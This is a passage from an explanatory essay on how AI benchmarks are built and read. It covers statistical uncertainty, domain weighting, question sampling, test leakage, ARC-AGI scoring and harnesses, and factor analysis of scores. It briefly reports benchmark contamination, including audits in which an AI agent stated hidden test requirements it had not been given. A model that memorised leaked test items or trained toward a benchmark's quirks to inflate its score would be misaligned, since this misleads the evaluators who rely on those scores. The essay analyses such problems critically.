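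The usual error bars can also be unreliable for small samples. They rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this works for benchmarks with thousands of questions but understates the uncertainty below a few hundred. For example, if a model answered all 100 tenancy questions correctly, the formula would give a standard error of zero, as though the model could never get one wrong. Yet a model that gets 97% of such questions right has nearly a 5% chance of a perfect score on 100 of them.

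The standard error also measures only the chance variation from sampling questions. Miller's formulas assume that the questions are a random sample from a vast, unseen population. If the builder made them up and thought mostly about deposits, the formulas will still give a small standard error, and adding more deposit questions will make it smaller.

### Whose weights?

Each domain counted for a quarter of the total because the builder wrote 100 questions for each. Suppose she now learns that, of the questions households ask in these four domains, 20% are about medicine labels, 20% about food safety, 30% about tenancy and 30% about tax. To estimate how often each model would answer such a household correctly, she multiplies each domain score by its share and adds up the results:

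Model A: 0.2 × 90 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.3 × 60 = 72%

Model B: 0.2 × 70 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.3 × 76 = 74.8%

Model B is now ahead, although neither model's answers have changed. The next table adds a household that asks mostly about its tenancy and tax return.

| Weights: medicine, food, tenancy, tax | Model A | Model B | A's lead | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 75.0% | 74.0% | +1.0 | 3.0 |
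| 20, 20, 30, 30 | 72.0% | 74.8% | −2.8 | 3.1 |
| 10, 10, 40, 40 | 66.0% | 76.4% | −10.4 | 3.7 |

Model B's lead in the middle row could also be due to chance, so the evidence for the reversal there is no stronger than the evidence for the original order. The lead in the bottom row is much larger than chance would explain. If the two health subjects have equal weights, and the two paperwork subjects do too, Model A leads whenever the health subjects together have more than about 47% of the total weight.

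The models differ by 16 points on tax and 20 on each of the other subjects, with standard errors of about 5.5 to 6.5. These gaps are too large to put down to luck, though the evidence is weakest for tax, so the builder has good evidence about which model is better at each subject. She can't determine which is better overall by adding more questions, because that depends on what a household asks, and therefore on how the subjects are weighted. She should state whose questions the weights describe, so that readers with different needs can apply different weights.

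Real benchmarks show the same effect. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) has 255,854 items, too many to run on every model, so it also has a smaller version with up to 150 items from each subject. One model scored 82.19% on the full set. If we weight its subject scores as the smaller version does, its overall score falls to about 80.1%. Both figures are correct, but they describe different mixtures of questions. The full set contains a great many medical questions, which the model answered well, while the smaller version gives more weight to legal and administrative subjects, where the model was weakest.

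Even if the builder states no weights, a plain percentage weights each domain by how many questions it happens to contain. NIST tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science benchmark, and found the chemistry questions particularly hard for them. A version with less chemistry would presumably have produced higher scores. Averaging by domain has a different problem, which is that the result depends on how the domains are divided. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes a similar problem in its own method for combining many benchmarks, where splitting one benchmark into two similar halves in effect doubles its weight. Suppose the household builder divides medicine labels into prescription and over-the-counter medicines, gives each of her five domains an equal weight, and finds that each model scores the same on both halves. Model A then gets 78% and Model B 73.2%,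 so the split has increased Model A's lead from 1 point to nearly 5.

Weights also affect how a builder should divide questions among domains. *CleanScore* (2026), a proposal for auditing benchmarks, recommends sampling separately by domain and difficulty, with more questions where the weight is large and the results vary most. With the weights in the middle row, that means more questions on tenancy and tax and fewer on medicine labels. It also advises using a pilot to set the number of questions in each group before anyone has seen the final results.

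### How builders choose questions in practice

Few published benchmarks meet these standards. The best evidence comes from Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, dating from 2018 or 2020, depending on the conference, to 2024. A keyword search of titles and abstracts cut these to 2,189. The language model GPT-4o mini then screened out papers that plainly didn't fit, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445.

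For each paper, one reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, where its items came from, how it scored them and what its authors concluded. A second reviewer independently assessed 46 of the papers. Agreement between reviewers averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

About 22% of the papers did not define what they were measuring. Of those that did, 48% used a contested definition, as benchmarks of "harmlessness" tend to. So only about four in ten benchmarks had a definition that most specialists would accept. A contested definition is mainly a problem for claims about ability, but a missing definition also undermines claims about a domain, because nobody can sample from a domain without knowing what belongs to it.

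Reviewers also recorded how the authors selected their items. In 12.3% of cases, the authors used only easily available datasets, a method called convenience sampling. Another 27.0% did so for part of the benchmark. The total is therefore about 39%, although only the 27% appears in the paper's recommendations. Just over half (55.2%) used at least some targeted sampling, in which authors map the space of possible tasks and deliberately pick items across it. Random sampling from a specified space was used in 17.1% of cases and was the only method in 7.0%.

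Of the benchmarks, 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2% used human exams or other existing sources (a benchmark could do both). Another benchmark was the only source for 7.7%.

Reusing an exam's questions can narrow a domain in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are manageable by hand. This suits an exam meant to test students' mathematics rather than their stamina at arithmetic. But a model's score on AIME would not predict how it does on similar problems with larger numbers, which language models found harder. For a benchmark that reuses these problems, "competition problems with easy arithmetic" would be a more accurate domain name than "mathematics".

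Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In the other 84%, readers had no direct way to tell whether a lead like Model A's 1 point reflected a real difference.

The review covers conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It also stops in 2024, and practice may have improved since then. Still, peer-reviewed benchmarks should be the most careful about method.

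### How much of working life benchmarks cover

Coverage is easiest to check when someone has already listed what a domain contains. O\*NET lists the tasks in American jobs, though imperfectly, and in 2026 the company Mercor compared that list with existing benchmarks. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* starts with 29 benchmarks that give AI systems work to carry out rather than questions to answer. A language model matched each benchmark prompt to any of O\*NET's 18,797 tasks that the prompt seemed to involve. Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five prompts matched it.

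By that measure the benchmarks covered 924 tasks, or about 5%. Of 923 occupations, 208 had at least one covered task, and six of the 22 job families had none. Mercor combined these results with estimates of how long people spend on each task and concluded that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage.

The gaps are also concentrated in certain occupations. Benchmarks covered 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Within law, they focused on lawyers' tasks and hardly covered those of legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work is similarly exposed to AI. A high score on these benchmarks may show that a model can draft a contract, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can do legal work as a whole, which includes handling the contract afterwards.

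Mercor has a commercial interest in finding gaps, because every job without a benchmark is a possible sale. According to Mercor's *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, it pays experts more than $4 million a day to train AI models and offers evaluation services to large companies. The coverage figure is also lower because Mercor left out benchmarks that leading models had already saturated and capped the number from any one job family. Mercor does say that its results are provisional and that any incomplete list of benchmarks will understate coverage.

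An academic study, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026), found a similar imbalance. It mapped 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks onto O\*NET, using a method that Mercor later followed. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work for 0.3%, although people do most of the work in both fields on computers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the imbalance arises because benchmark builders favour tasks that are easy to describe and to check automatically. The two studies could share errors because they share a method, but Wang and colleagues, unlike Mercor, had no evaluation business to promote. The imbalance is therefore probably real, even if Mercor's 90% is too high.

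Mercor's standard is generous in one respect, because five prompts are enough to show that a benchmark includes a task but give only a very rough estimate of how well a model performs it. A model that gets three of five right scores 60%, with a standard error of about 22 points.

### If hardly anyone samples a domain properly

These findings raise an objection to benchmarks of chosen questions. Such benchmarks are supposed to be useful because their scores extend to the rest of a domain, but few builders do what that claim requires. Perhaps even this modest alternative to measuring intelligence is mostly unachievable.

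Many existing benchmarks can't support a claim about a whole domain, and their builders should make claims only about the questions they asked. "The model answered 60% of these 100 questions, which we collected from three websites" is true and may be useful to someone. A builder can also narrow the domain to fit the questions. If all her questions are about deposits, she can make a claim about deposits, provided that she sampled questions on that topic fairly.

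Poor sampling weakens a claim about ability or intelligence at least as much as it weakens a claim about tenancy law. Anyone who reads a tenancy score as a sign of legal reasoning also needs the questions to represent something wider than themselves, and legal reasoning covers much more than tenancy law.

A claim about a domain can be somewhat credible even if the questions aren't a perfect random sample. To check it, the builder can ask a housing adviser who has never seen her questions to write another hundred from the same definition. If Model A got 60% on the original set and both sets are fair samples, it should score between about 46% and 74% on the new one. A score of 35% would show that something was wrong with one of the sets. A score of 58% would be mildly encouraging, but the range is so wide that the check can detect only large failures.

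### Leaked questions and training for the test

A sample can be fair when the builder draws it and stop being fair later. Once she publishes the 400 questions, copies may end up in training data, and a model trained on the answers can repeat them. The list claim is still true of that model, because it did answer those questions correctly, but its score is weaker evidence for the domain claim, because it won't have been trained on the answer to the next tenant's question.

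*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchleaking" for cases where a benchmark's test items enter the training data, and "benchmaxxing" for training aimed at a benchmark without seeing its test items. The paper tested for leaks by giving four publicly available base models, which have had only their initial training on large amounts of text, some items from each of 20 benchmarks and letting them continue the text. Some models wrote out other items from the same benchmark, including options and answers, that were not in the prompt. The paper also cites audits in which, in 23% of its attempts, an AI agent stated hidden test requirements it had not been given, whereas its predecessor never did.

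The proposed "Anti-Hack score" counts every leaked item as wrong. Suppose 20 of the 100 questions on medicine labels leaked and Model A answered all 20 correctly. Its Anti-Hack score on medicine labels is 70% instead of 90%. Its total drops from 75% to 70%, which is below Model B's 74% if nothing leaked to Model B. This correction is harsh because Model A might have answered some of those questions correctly without the leak. It makes more sense to exclude the leaked questions when making a claim about the domain. Model A got 70 of the remaining 80 right, or 87.5%, which is a reasonable estimate for the domain as long as the leaked questions were no easier or harder than the others.

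Both corrections depend on finding the leaks, and deleting exact copies from the training data doesn't remove them all. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data can still lead a model to the right answer. Writing new questions is a more direct check. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on new problems resembling those in GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics benchmark, and they consider contamination the likely reason.

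Training aimed at a test is harder to judge, because some of it also improves the model's ability in the domain. If a developer wants a better score on the tenancy questions and trains its model on all of English housing law, the model may well get better at helping tenants. In that case, the higher score still supports the claim about the domain. The claim fails when the model gets better only at handling features of the benchmark, such as its format or the topics it covers most. This can happen without any bad intent. Bean and colleagues observe that when many researchers try to improve on the same benchmark, the techniques that persist are the ones that suit it.

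Coding benchmarks show how quickly these problems can arise. SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on making changes to real software projects, was released in August 2024, and developers widely used it to report progress. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called it "increasingly contaminated" and recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI later reported that leading models' success rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models did become much better at programming over this period, so a large part of that rise could be real, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

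The obvious defence is to keep the questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on datasets their developers have not seen. But when a benchmark's questions are chosen, secrecy also prevents critics from objecting to individual questions or noticing that eviction is missing. The household builder could compromise by randomly splitting each domain's questions in half, publishing one half so that anyone could inspect what she covers, and withholding the other. If Model A scored over about 8 points higher on the published half than on the secret half, chance would be an unlikely explanation and she should suspect a leak.

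## What is the case for measuring general intelligence?

A model trained on all of English housing law may give tenants better advice without improving at anything else. People who want benchmarks to measure general intelligence can therefore accept that a list of chosen questions is truthful and useful, but still object that it doesn't measure how an AI system copes with something nobody prepared it for, which is what they most want to know. A tenant whose landlord changed the locks while she was in hospital may need an assistant that can handle a situation it wasn't prepared for.

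### Buying skill

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives the best-known version of this argument, using chess as an example. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have learned, and we can infer that she could have learned many other things too. The inference fails for a chess program because its developers may have written the skill into it or trained it on an enormous number of games.

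Chollet says that developers can "buy" as much skill at a task as they like by building in knowledge, which he calls priors, or by adding training data, which he calls experience. A high score may then reflect how much knowledge and data the developer supplied for that task, and be little evidence of what the system could learn next. Testing more tasks doesn't solve the problem if developers know in advance what the tasks will be, because they can prepare the system for each one in the same way.

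He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. His full formula is long, but without its weights it comes to roughly this:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [ skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

Generalization difficulty is how much a task differs from what the system has already encountered. A system scores highly if it learns to do unfamiliar tasks well with little relevant prior knowledge and little practice.

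Suppose two assistants each answer 80% of the tenancy questions correctly, but one trained on a million pages of housing law and the other on a single forty-page guide. The household builder would give them the same score, and a tenant with an ordinary question would have no reason to prefer either. Chollet's formula rates the second far higher. If Parliament rewrote tenancy law, the second assistant would need only a new guide, while the first might need another million pages.

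That is a good reason to want a measure of general intelligence, but it isn't an objection to using the household benchmark to test tenancy advice. Chollet calls task-specific performance "a perfectly appropriate and effective measure" when the system's only purpose is to handle that task. He thinks it inadequate for systems that must deal with situations their creators didn't plan for, such as personal assistants. A buyer who wants an assistant for everything therefore needs more evidence than a score on the household benchmark.

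### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet published his definition along with a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, runs the test and its successors. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorized answers are useless. The puzzles avoid language and general knowledge, and rely only on ideas that people have from early childhood, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical.

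According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), language models that answered immediately did badly on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles no matter how much training data they had, even as their scores on other benchmarks rose. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose sharply only when OpenAI's o1 and o3 models began to reason at length before answering. The foundation says no other benchmark at the time pinpointed this change. It has an interest in saying so, but the episode does support Chollet, because the puzzles distinguished between two ways of building models, and the one that scored higher went on to produce capable coding agents.

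ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same type, which take people about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small computer games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player is not told the rules or the goal, and has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and then complete a series of increasingly difficult levels.

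The designers tried to make each game new. They checked whether one program could solve two of the games while being less than half as long as two separate solutions. If it could, the games were probably too similar. They also tested the games with random play and required that it beat a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

An AI gets credit for finishing a level quickly. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a actions, its score for that level is

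S = (h / a)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline to finish a level gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so the last level of a six-level game is worth 6/21, or about 29%, of the game's score. An AI can earn slightly more than 100% on a level by beating the baseline, but its overall score, which is the average across games, cannot exceed 100%.

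### What "100%" means for people

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of these games. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation paid 458 members of the public to try the games at a test centre in San Francisco. The foundation kept a game if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished every level. Those two could be different people for each game, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that an ordinary person, or any one person, could solve them all.

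ARC Prize published the results for the 25 public games, which it describes as easier than the rest. People finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Everyone who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 people finished bp35.

The baseline h also leaves out failures. For each level, ARC Prize uses the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so someone who gave up on level 3 has no effect on the baseline for level 4. Until a revision in 2026, ARC Prize used a stricter baseline, the second-best player's number of actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average tester would have scored about 48% on the public games.

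The grid puzzles have a similar problem. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that the 100% human score listed for ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two people solved at least part of each puzzle. Its author knows of nobody who has scored 100% on the 120 puzzles used to rank AI systems.

A model that scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore well ahead of a typical person, and a model at 50% is probably about level with one. This matters more for a claim about human-level intelligence than for a claim about games, because whether a model is at human level depends on which people ARC Prize compares it with.

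### The scores of 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, no leading model scored above 0.5%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows the model each screen and passes on its moves. In July, OpenAI complained that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted its oldest records once they grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old records instead, its GPT-5.6 Sol model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

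ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, give results for the Standard harness. The table compares these results with the highest score ARC Prize has published for each model.

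| Model | Standard harness | Highest published score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first in one column and third in the other. Someone who only wants to know how well these models play the games can report both results and explain how each was produced. But judging which model is more intelligent requires deciding which harness reveals intelligence. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should manage with the Standard harness. However, the people at the test centre could remember their thinking from the previous move, so the Provider Adapter seems the fairer comparison with them. The Decoder reports that Chollet acknowledges that different settings for different companies may create a parity problem, but accepts this as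 long as everyone clearly reports the settings and the cost.

With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before launching the test, ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games.

However, "efficiency" covers only moves in the game. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper openly folds time, computing and data into that one count, and there is no limit on how long a model may reason between moves. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or some $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each one they solved. The count also leaves out what a model learned in training, although Chollet's formula divides by priors as well as experience. The designers try to make priors irrelevant by inventing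 games unlike any the model has seen. If a game does resemble earlier ones, a low move count may reflect practice in training.

### Ten abilities from the study of people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It turns this definition into a score from 0% to 100% by listing what such an adult's mind can do.

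Their list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. They mainly used factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities below those. Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow the theory to some extent.

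Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten of the broad abilities and give each a tenth of the total score. They divide each ability into smaller parts. General knowledge, for example, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, each counting for 2% of the total. They report scores for two OpenAI models.

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
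| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework still gave scores for only these two models. Both are now well behind the leading models, so the 57% is not an estimate of what AI can do today.

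Choosing questions by domain does not by itself avoid a claim about general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues chose domains such as mathematics, history and reading, wrote tasks for each, gave them weights and added up the results, much as the household builder did with medicine labels and tenancy law. Yet they say that a score of 100% signifies AGI. The household builder avoids that claim only because she makes a weaker one and keeps to it.

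Hendrycks and colleagues say that their framework specifies tasks rather than providing a dataset. Anyone can assess a model on these tasks by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This protects the framework from leaks and saturation, since there is no fixed set of questions to learn. But two assessors may choose different tests and reach different totals, which can't happen in the same way with 400 fixed questions.

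### Does the human theory apply to models?

The theory gives Hendrycks and colleagues a reason to think their list is fairly complete, which the household builder lacks. If she leaves out childcare, a critic can say only that it matters too, but a critic of a list without working memory could point to decades of evidence that it is a distinct part of human thinking. The theory also connects each task to a narrow ability and each narrow ability to a broad one, which is the kind of network that Salaudeen and colleagues found missing for AI. Salaudeen also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*.

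However, the evidence comes from people. Factor analysis of human scores shows which abilities vary together across people, but it can't show that the same abilities vary together across language models, which learn differently and don't go through childhood or schooling as we do.

GPT-5's scores suggest that abilities found together in people don't always occur together in AI models. It got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. That combination would be extraordinary in a person, because people learn mathematics by remembering what they studied earlier. A good mathematics score is therefore indirect evidence that a person can remember new material, but it isn't evidence that GPT-5 can, because the model learned its mathematics in training and couldn't store new facts afterwards.

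Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that this is why they test all ten abilities separately. They don't infer one from another, so they don't need the human correlations to hold. That seems right, and testing each ability separately is a good way to find gaps. But if the correlations needn't hold, the theory contributes only a sensible checklist of what people can do, and the total score is an index of human-like abilities. To call that total a measure of general intelligence in a machine, they would need evidence about machines. Statistical evidence of a general factor in benchmark scores is one candidate.

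Six years earlier, Chollet had warned against using such a theory too literally. He wrote that psychologists still disagree about the number and arrangement of abilities, and that existing schemes should at best inspire tests for AI. He also wanted to leave out crystallized abilities, such as reading and writing, which people acquire through experience. He preferred fluid abilities, which people use to deal with new problems.

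The disagreement changes the scores a good deal. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which depend mostly on what someone has learned, supplied 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. Without them, GPT-5 would have 28 of a possible 70 points, or 40%, and GPT-4's score would fall from 27% to 13%. Chollet would presumably attribute many of the excluded points to training data rather than intelligence.

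The equal weights are open to the same objection as the household builder's. Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably chose them to favour breadth, but nothing in the theory implies that speed matters as much as reasoning. Adding the scores also lets a strength make up for a weakness. A model with full marks on nine abilities and zero for long-term memory storage would score 90%, even though it would retain nothing it learned from one day to the next. If we multiplied the ten scores instead, both GPT-4 and GPT-5 would get zero. Neither rule is obviously right, and the choice depends on what we think general intelligence is.

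It is also unclear whether the two leading approaches measure the same thing. ARC-AGI-3 mostly tests on-the-spot reasoning and planning, which make up a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' total. A model could do very well at its games and still score poorly on hearing, memory and general knowledge. If both tests measure general intelligence, they should rank models in roughly the same order, but published totals for only two models are too few to check this.

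### Can narrow training beat an intelligence test?

Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault argue that a system can pass a narrow test after narrow training, but can't pass a good intelligence test that way. If they are right, a high score on a good intelligence test would have to come from an ability that the system can also use elsewhere. No list of domain questions can offer that assurance, because a high score on tenancy law, for example, may come from studying tenancy law.

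The first half of the argument is true, but it doesn't show that a tenancy benchmark is defective. The second half depends on the word "good", because if a system passes an intelligence test through narrow training, a defender can always conclude that the test wasn't a good one. The argument therefore sets a standard for intelligence tests, and we need separate evidence about whether any actual test meets it.

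ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 were serious attempts to meet it, but their designers think they partly failed. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could prepare a model for such tests. The model generates new puzzles in the same style, solves them, checks the answers automatically and trains on its successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, it has covered so many possible puzzles that the ones in the test are no longer very new to it. The foundation believes something like this happened with leading models, intentionally or not.

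Google's Gemini 3 had evidently seen ARC puzzles before it was tested on them. ARC files represent colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The foundation gave the model only the numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to green and magenta correctly. This doesn't show how much of its score came from practice, since a model that recognizes the format may still have to reason through each puzzle.

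Small specialized systems are a bigger problem for the argument. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize lists Beam 1.0, a general model released in October 2026, at 23.5%. The two results may not come from the same puzzles, so the comparison is rough. Still, it's hard to believe that such a small model is the more generally intelligent of the two.

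ARC-AGI-3 has stronger defences. Its designers deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, and the official leaderboard tries to exclude systems prepared specially for the test. The designers found that such preparation can raise scores on some games without helping on others. They hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with and without it.

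Models still went from under 1% to 100% in about eight months. Developers may have trained on similar games, or models may have become much better at learning unfamiliar things, and both are probably true to some degree. The best evidence for real improvement comes from outside the games. According to Faisal, the organizers see the same goal-setting and planning skills in the year's mathematical results, which include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Practice with coloured grids doesn't explain those results. But the broad reading of the score then depends on evidence the test can't supply by itself.

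### What the games leave out

After GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC Prize's test, the organization wrote that the model had made meaningful progress towards generalization, but that it was not claiming the model was AGI. It said the games have a "tightly bounded scope and format", behave predictably and have definite goals, unlike much of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, called the result impressive but not proof of AGI. He expected the model to have many problems with open-ended tasks.

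This limitation makes low scores more informative than high ones. A model that can't learn a game many people pick up in a few minutes lacks something that people have, at least under those test conditions, but a model that learns every game may still lack something that no game requires. The foundation accepts this and says that its tests measure the "residual gap" between AI and people. It looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and replaces them when models master them. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, which it plans to launch in early 2027, will be about inventing new ideas.

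That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes the scores hard to read as a scale of intelligence. The same model may score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and 2% on ARC-AGI-4, because the designers will have deliberately chosen new tasks that models like it fail.

### Measuring generality instead

In *On the Measure of a Model* (2025), Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They define generality as how many different tasks a system can perform and how reliably it performs them. Measuring this would still provide much of what people want from an intelligence test. For example, someone choosing an assistant for unpredictable questions cares about breadth and reliability, and she can observe both without deciding what intelligence is.

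The household scores show how such a measure might work. Suppose we call a model reliable in a domain if it answers at least 70% of the questions correctly. Model B, with scores of 70, 70, 80 and 76, is reliable in all four domains. Model A, with 90, 90, 60 and 60, is reliable in only two, although its total is higher. If we raise the threshold to 85%, Model A is still reliable in two domains, but Model B is reliable in none. The ranking depends on the threshold, so whoever sets the threshold has to justify it.

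A builder who calls a model general also has to say which tasks count. Four domains are too few to justify the word "general", and forty might be too few as well. Sampling tasks across many domains raises the same problems as sampling them within tenancy law, but on a larger scale. If she names the range, for example "the 40 most common subjects of household questions", she is making a claim about a large domain. If she says only that the model is general, she is predicting how it will perform on tasks she hasn't sampled, and she needs much the same evidence as someone who says it is intelligent.

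### Which tests owe evidence for the general claim

ARC-AGI is designed to measure general intelligence, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* calls it "the only AI benchmark that measures our progress towards general intelligence". The design would be hard to explain otherwise, because someone who only wanted AI to play games would have no reason to hide the instructions, remove all words and compare every move with a human baseline. *A Definition of AGI* also claims to measure general intelligence, since it treats a score of 100% as AGI. Both therefore need evidence that their scores predict how models handle tasks unlike those they test, and that special preparation doesn't account for the results. ARC Prize has done a fair amount to address preparation but less to show that scores predict performance on other tasks, for which its main evidence is the episode with reasoning models. *A Definition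 of AGI* draws on a theory that is well tested in people, but it has so far scored only two models.

The builder of a benchmark of tenancy questions, drug labels or software repairs doesn't have to show any of this if she chose the items because someone needs them done and reports the score as the share done correctly. She would have to show it if she offered the score as a sign of how the model would handle anything else. ARC-AGI-3 can avoid this requirement too, because its results also support a claim about only the tasks it contains. GPT-6.2 Astra finished every level of 55 unfamiliar games, and that is true whatever intelligence turns out to be.

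## Do correlated scores show that benchmarks measure one general ability?

The household builder can decline to make a claim about intelligence, but her scores may still be evidence of it. Models that do well in one domain tend to do well in others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Pairs of benchmarks from the same category, such as two on mathematics, had a median correlation of 0.79, not much higher than the 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

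The correlation between models' scores in different domains is the strongest empirical objection to describing a benchmark as a list of chosen questions. If a model's score on tenancy law depends mostly on how capable it is overall, a tenancy benchmark measures general ability whether or not its builder claims it does.

### How to calculate a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called g, was the reason. Researchers now look for the same pattern in AI by testing whether models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

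Researchers start with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale the columns to the same average and spread, so that a benchmark with widely scattered scores doesn't dominate, and calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. Then they find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, which is called the first principal component. Its share of the total variance shows how much of the difference between models a single number can reproduce.

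If all K benchmarks have the same correlation r with one another, and r isn't negative, that share is

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If four benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.7, the first principal component explains 77.5% of the variance in their scores, compared with 25% if they are unrelated. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed twelve benchmarks as they appeared on a public leaderboard in July 2026. Their average correlation was 0.79, which predicts a share of 81%, and the measured share was 79.4%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the usual figure for people at 40–60%, so the pattern is stronger in AI models.

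Factor analysis goes a step further by assuming that each score has a shared part and a part of its own:

score on benchmark j = λⱼ × g + remainder

The number λⱼ, called a loading, shows how closely scores on benchmark j follow the shared part. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. Researchers choose the loadings that best reproduce the correlations they observed. If one shared part, or factor, can't reproduce them well enough, they add a second and perhaps a third. To decide how many to keep, they often run the same calculation on random numbers and keep only the factors that are larger than chance would produce.

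These steps do not depend on what the questions were about or why the scores differ. The same calculation would find a general factor in children's heights, shoe sizes and vocabularies, because all three increase with age.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

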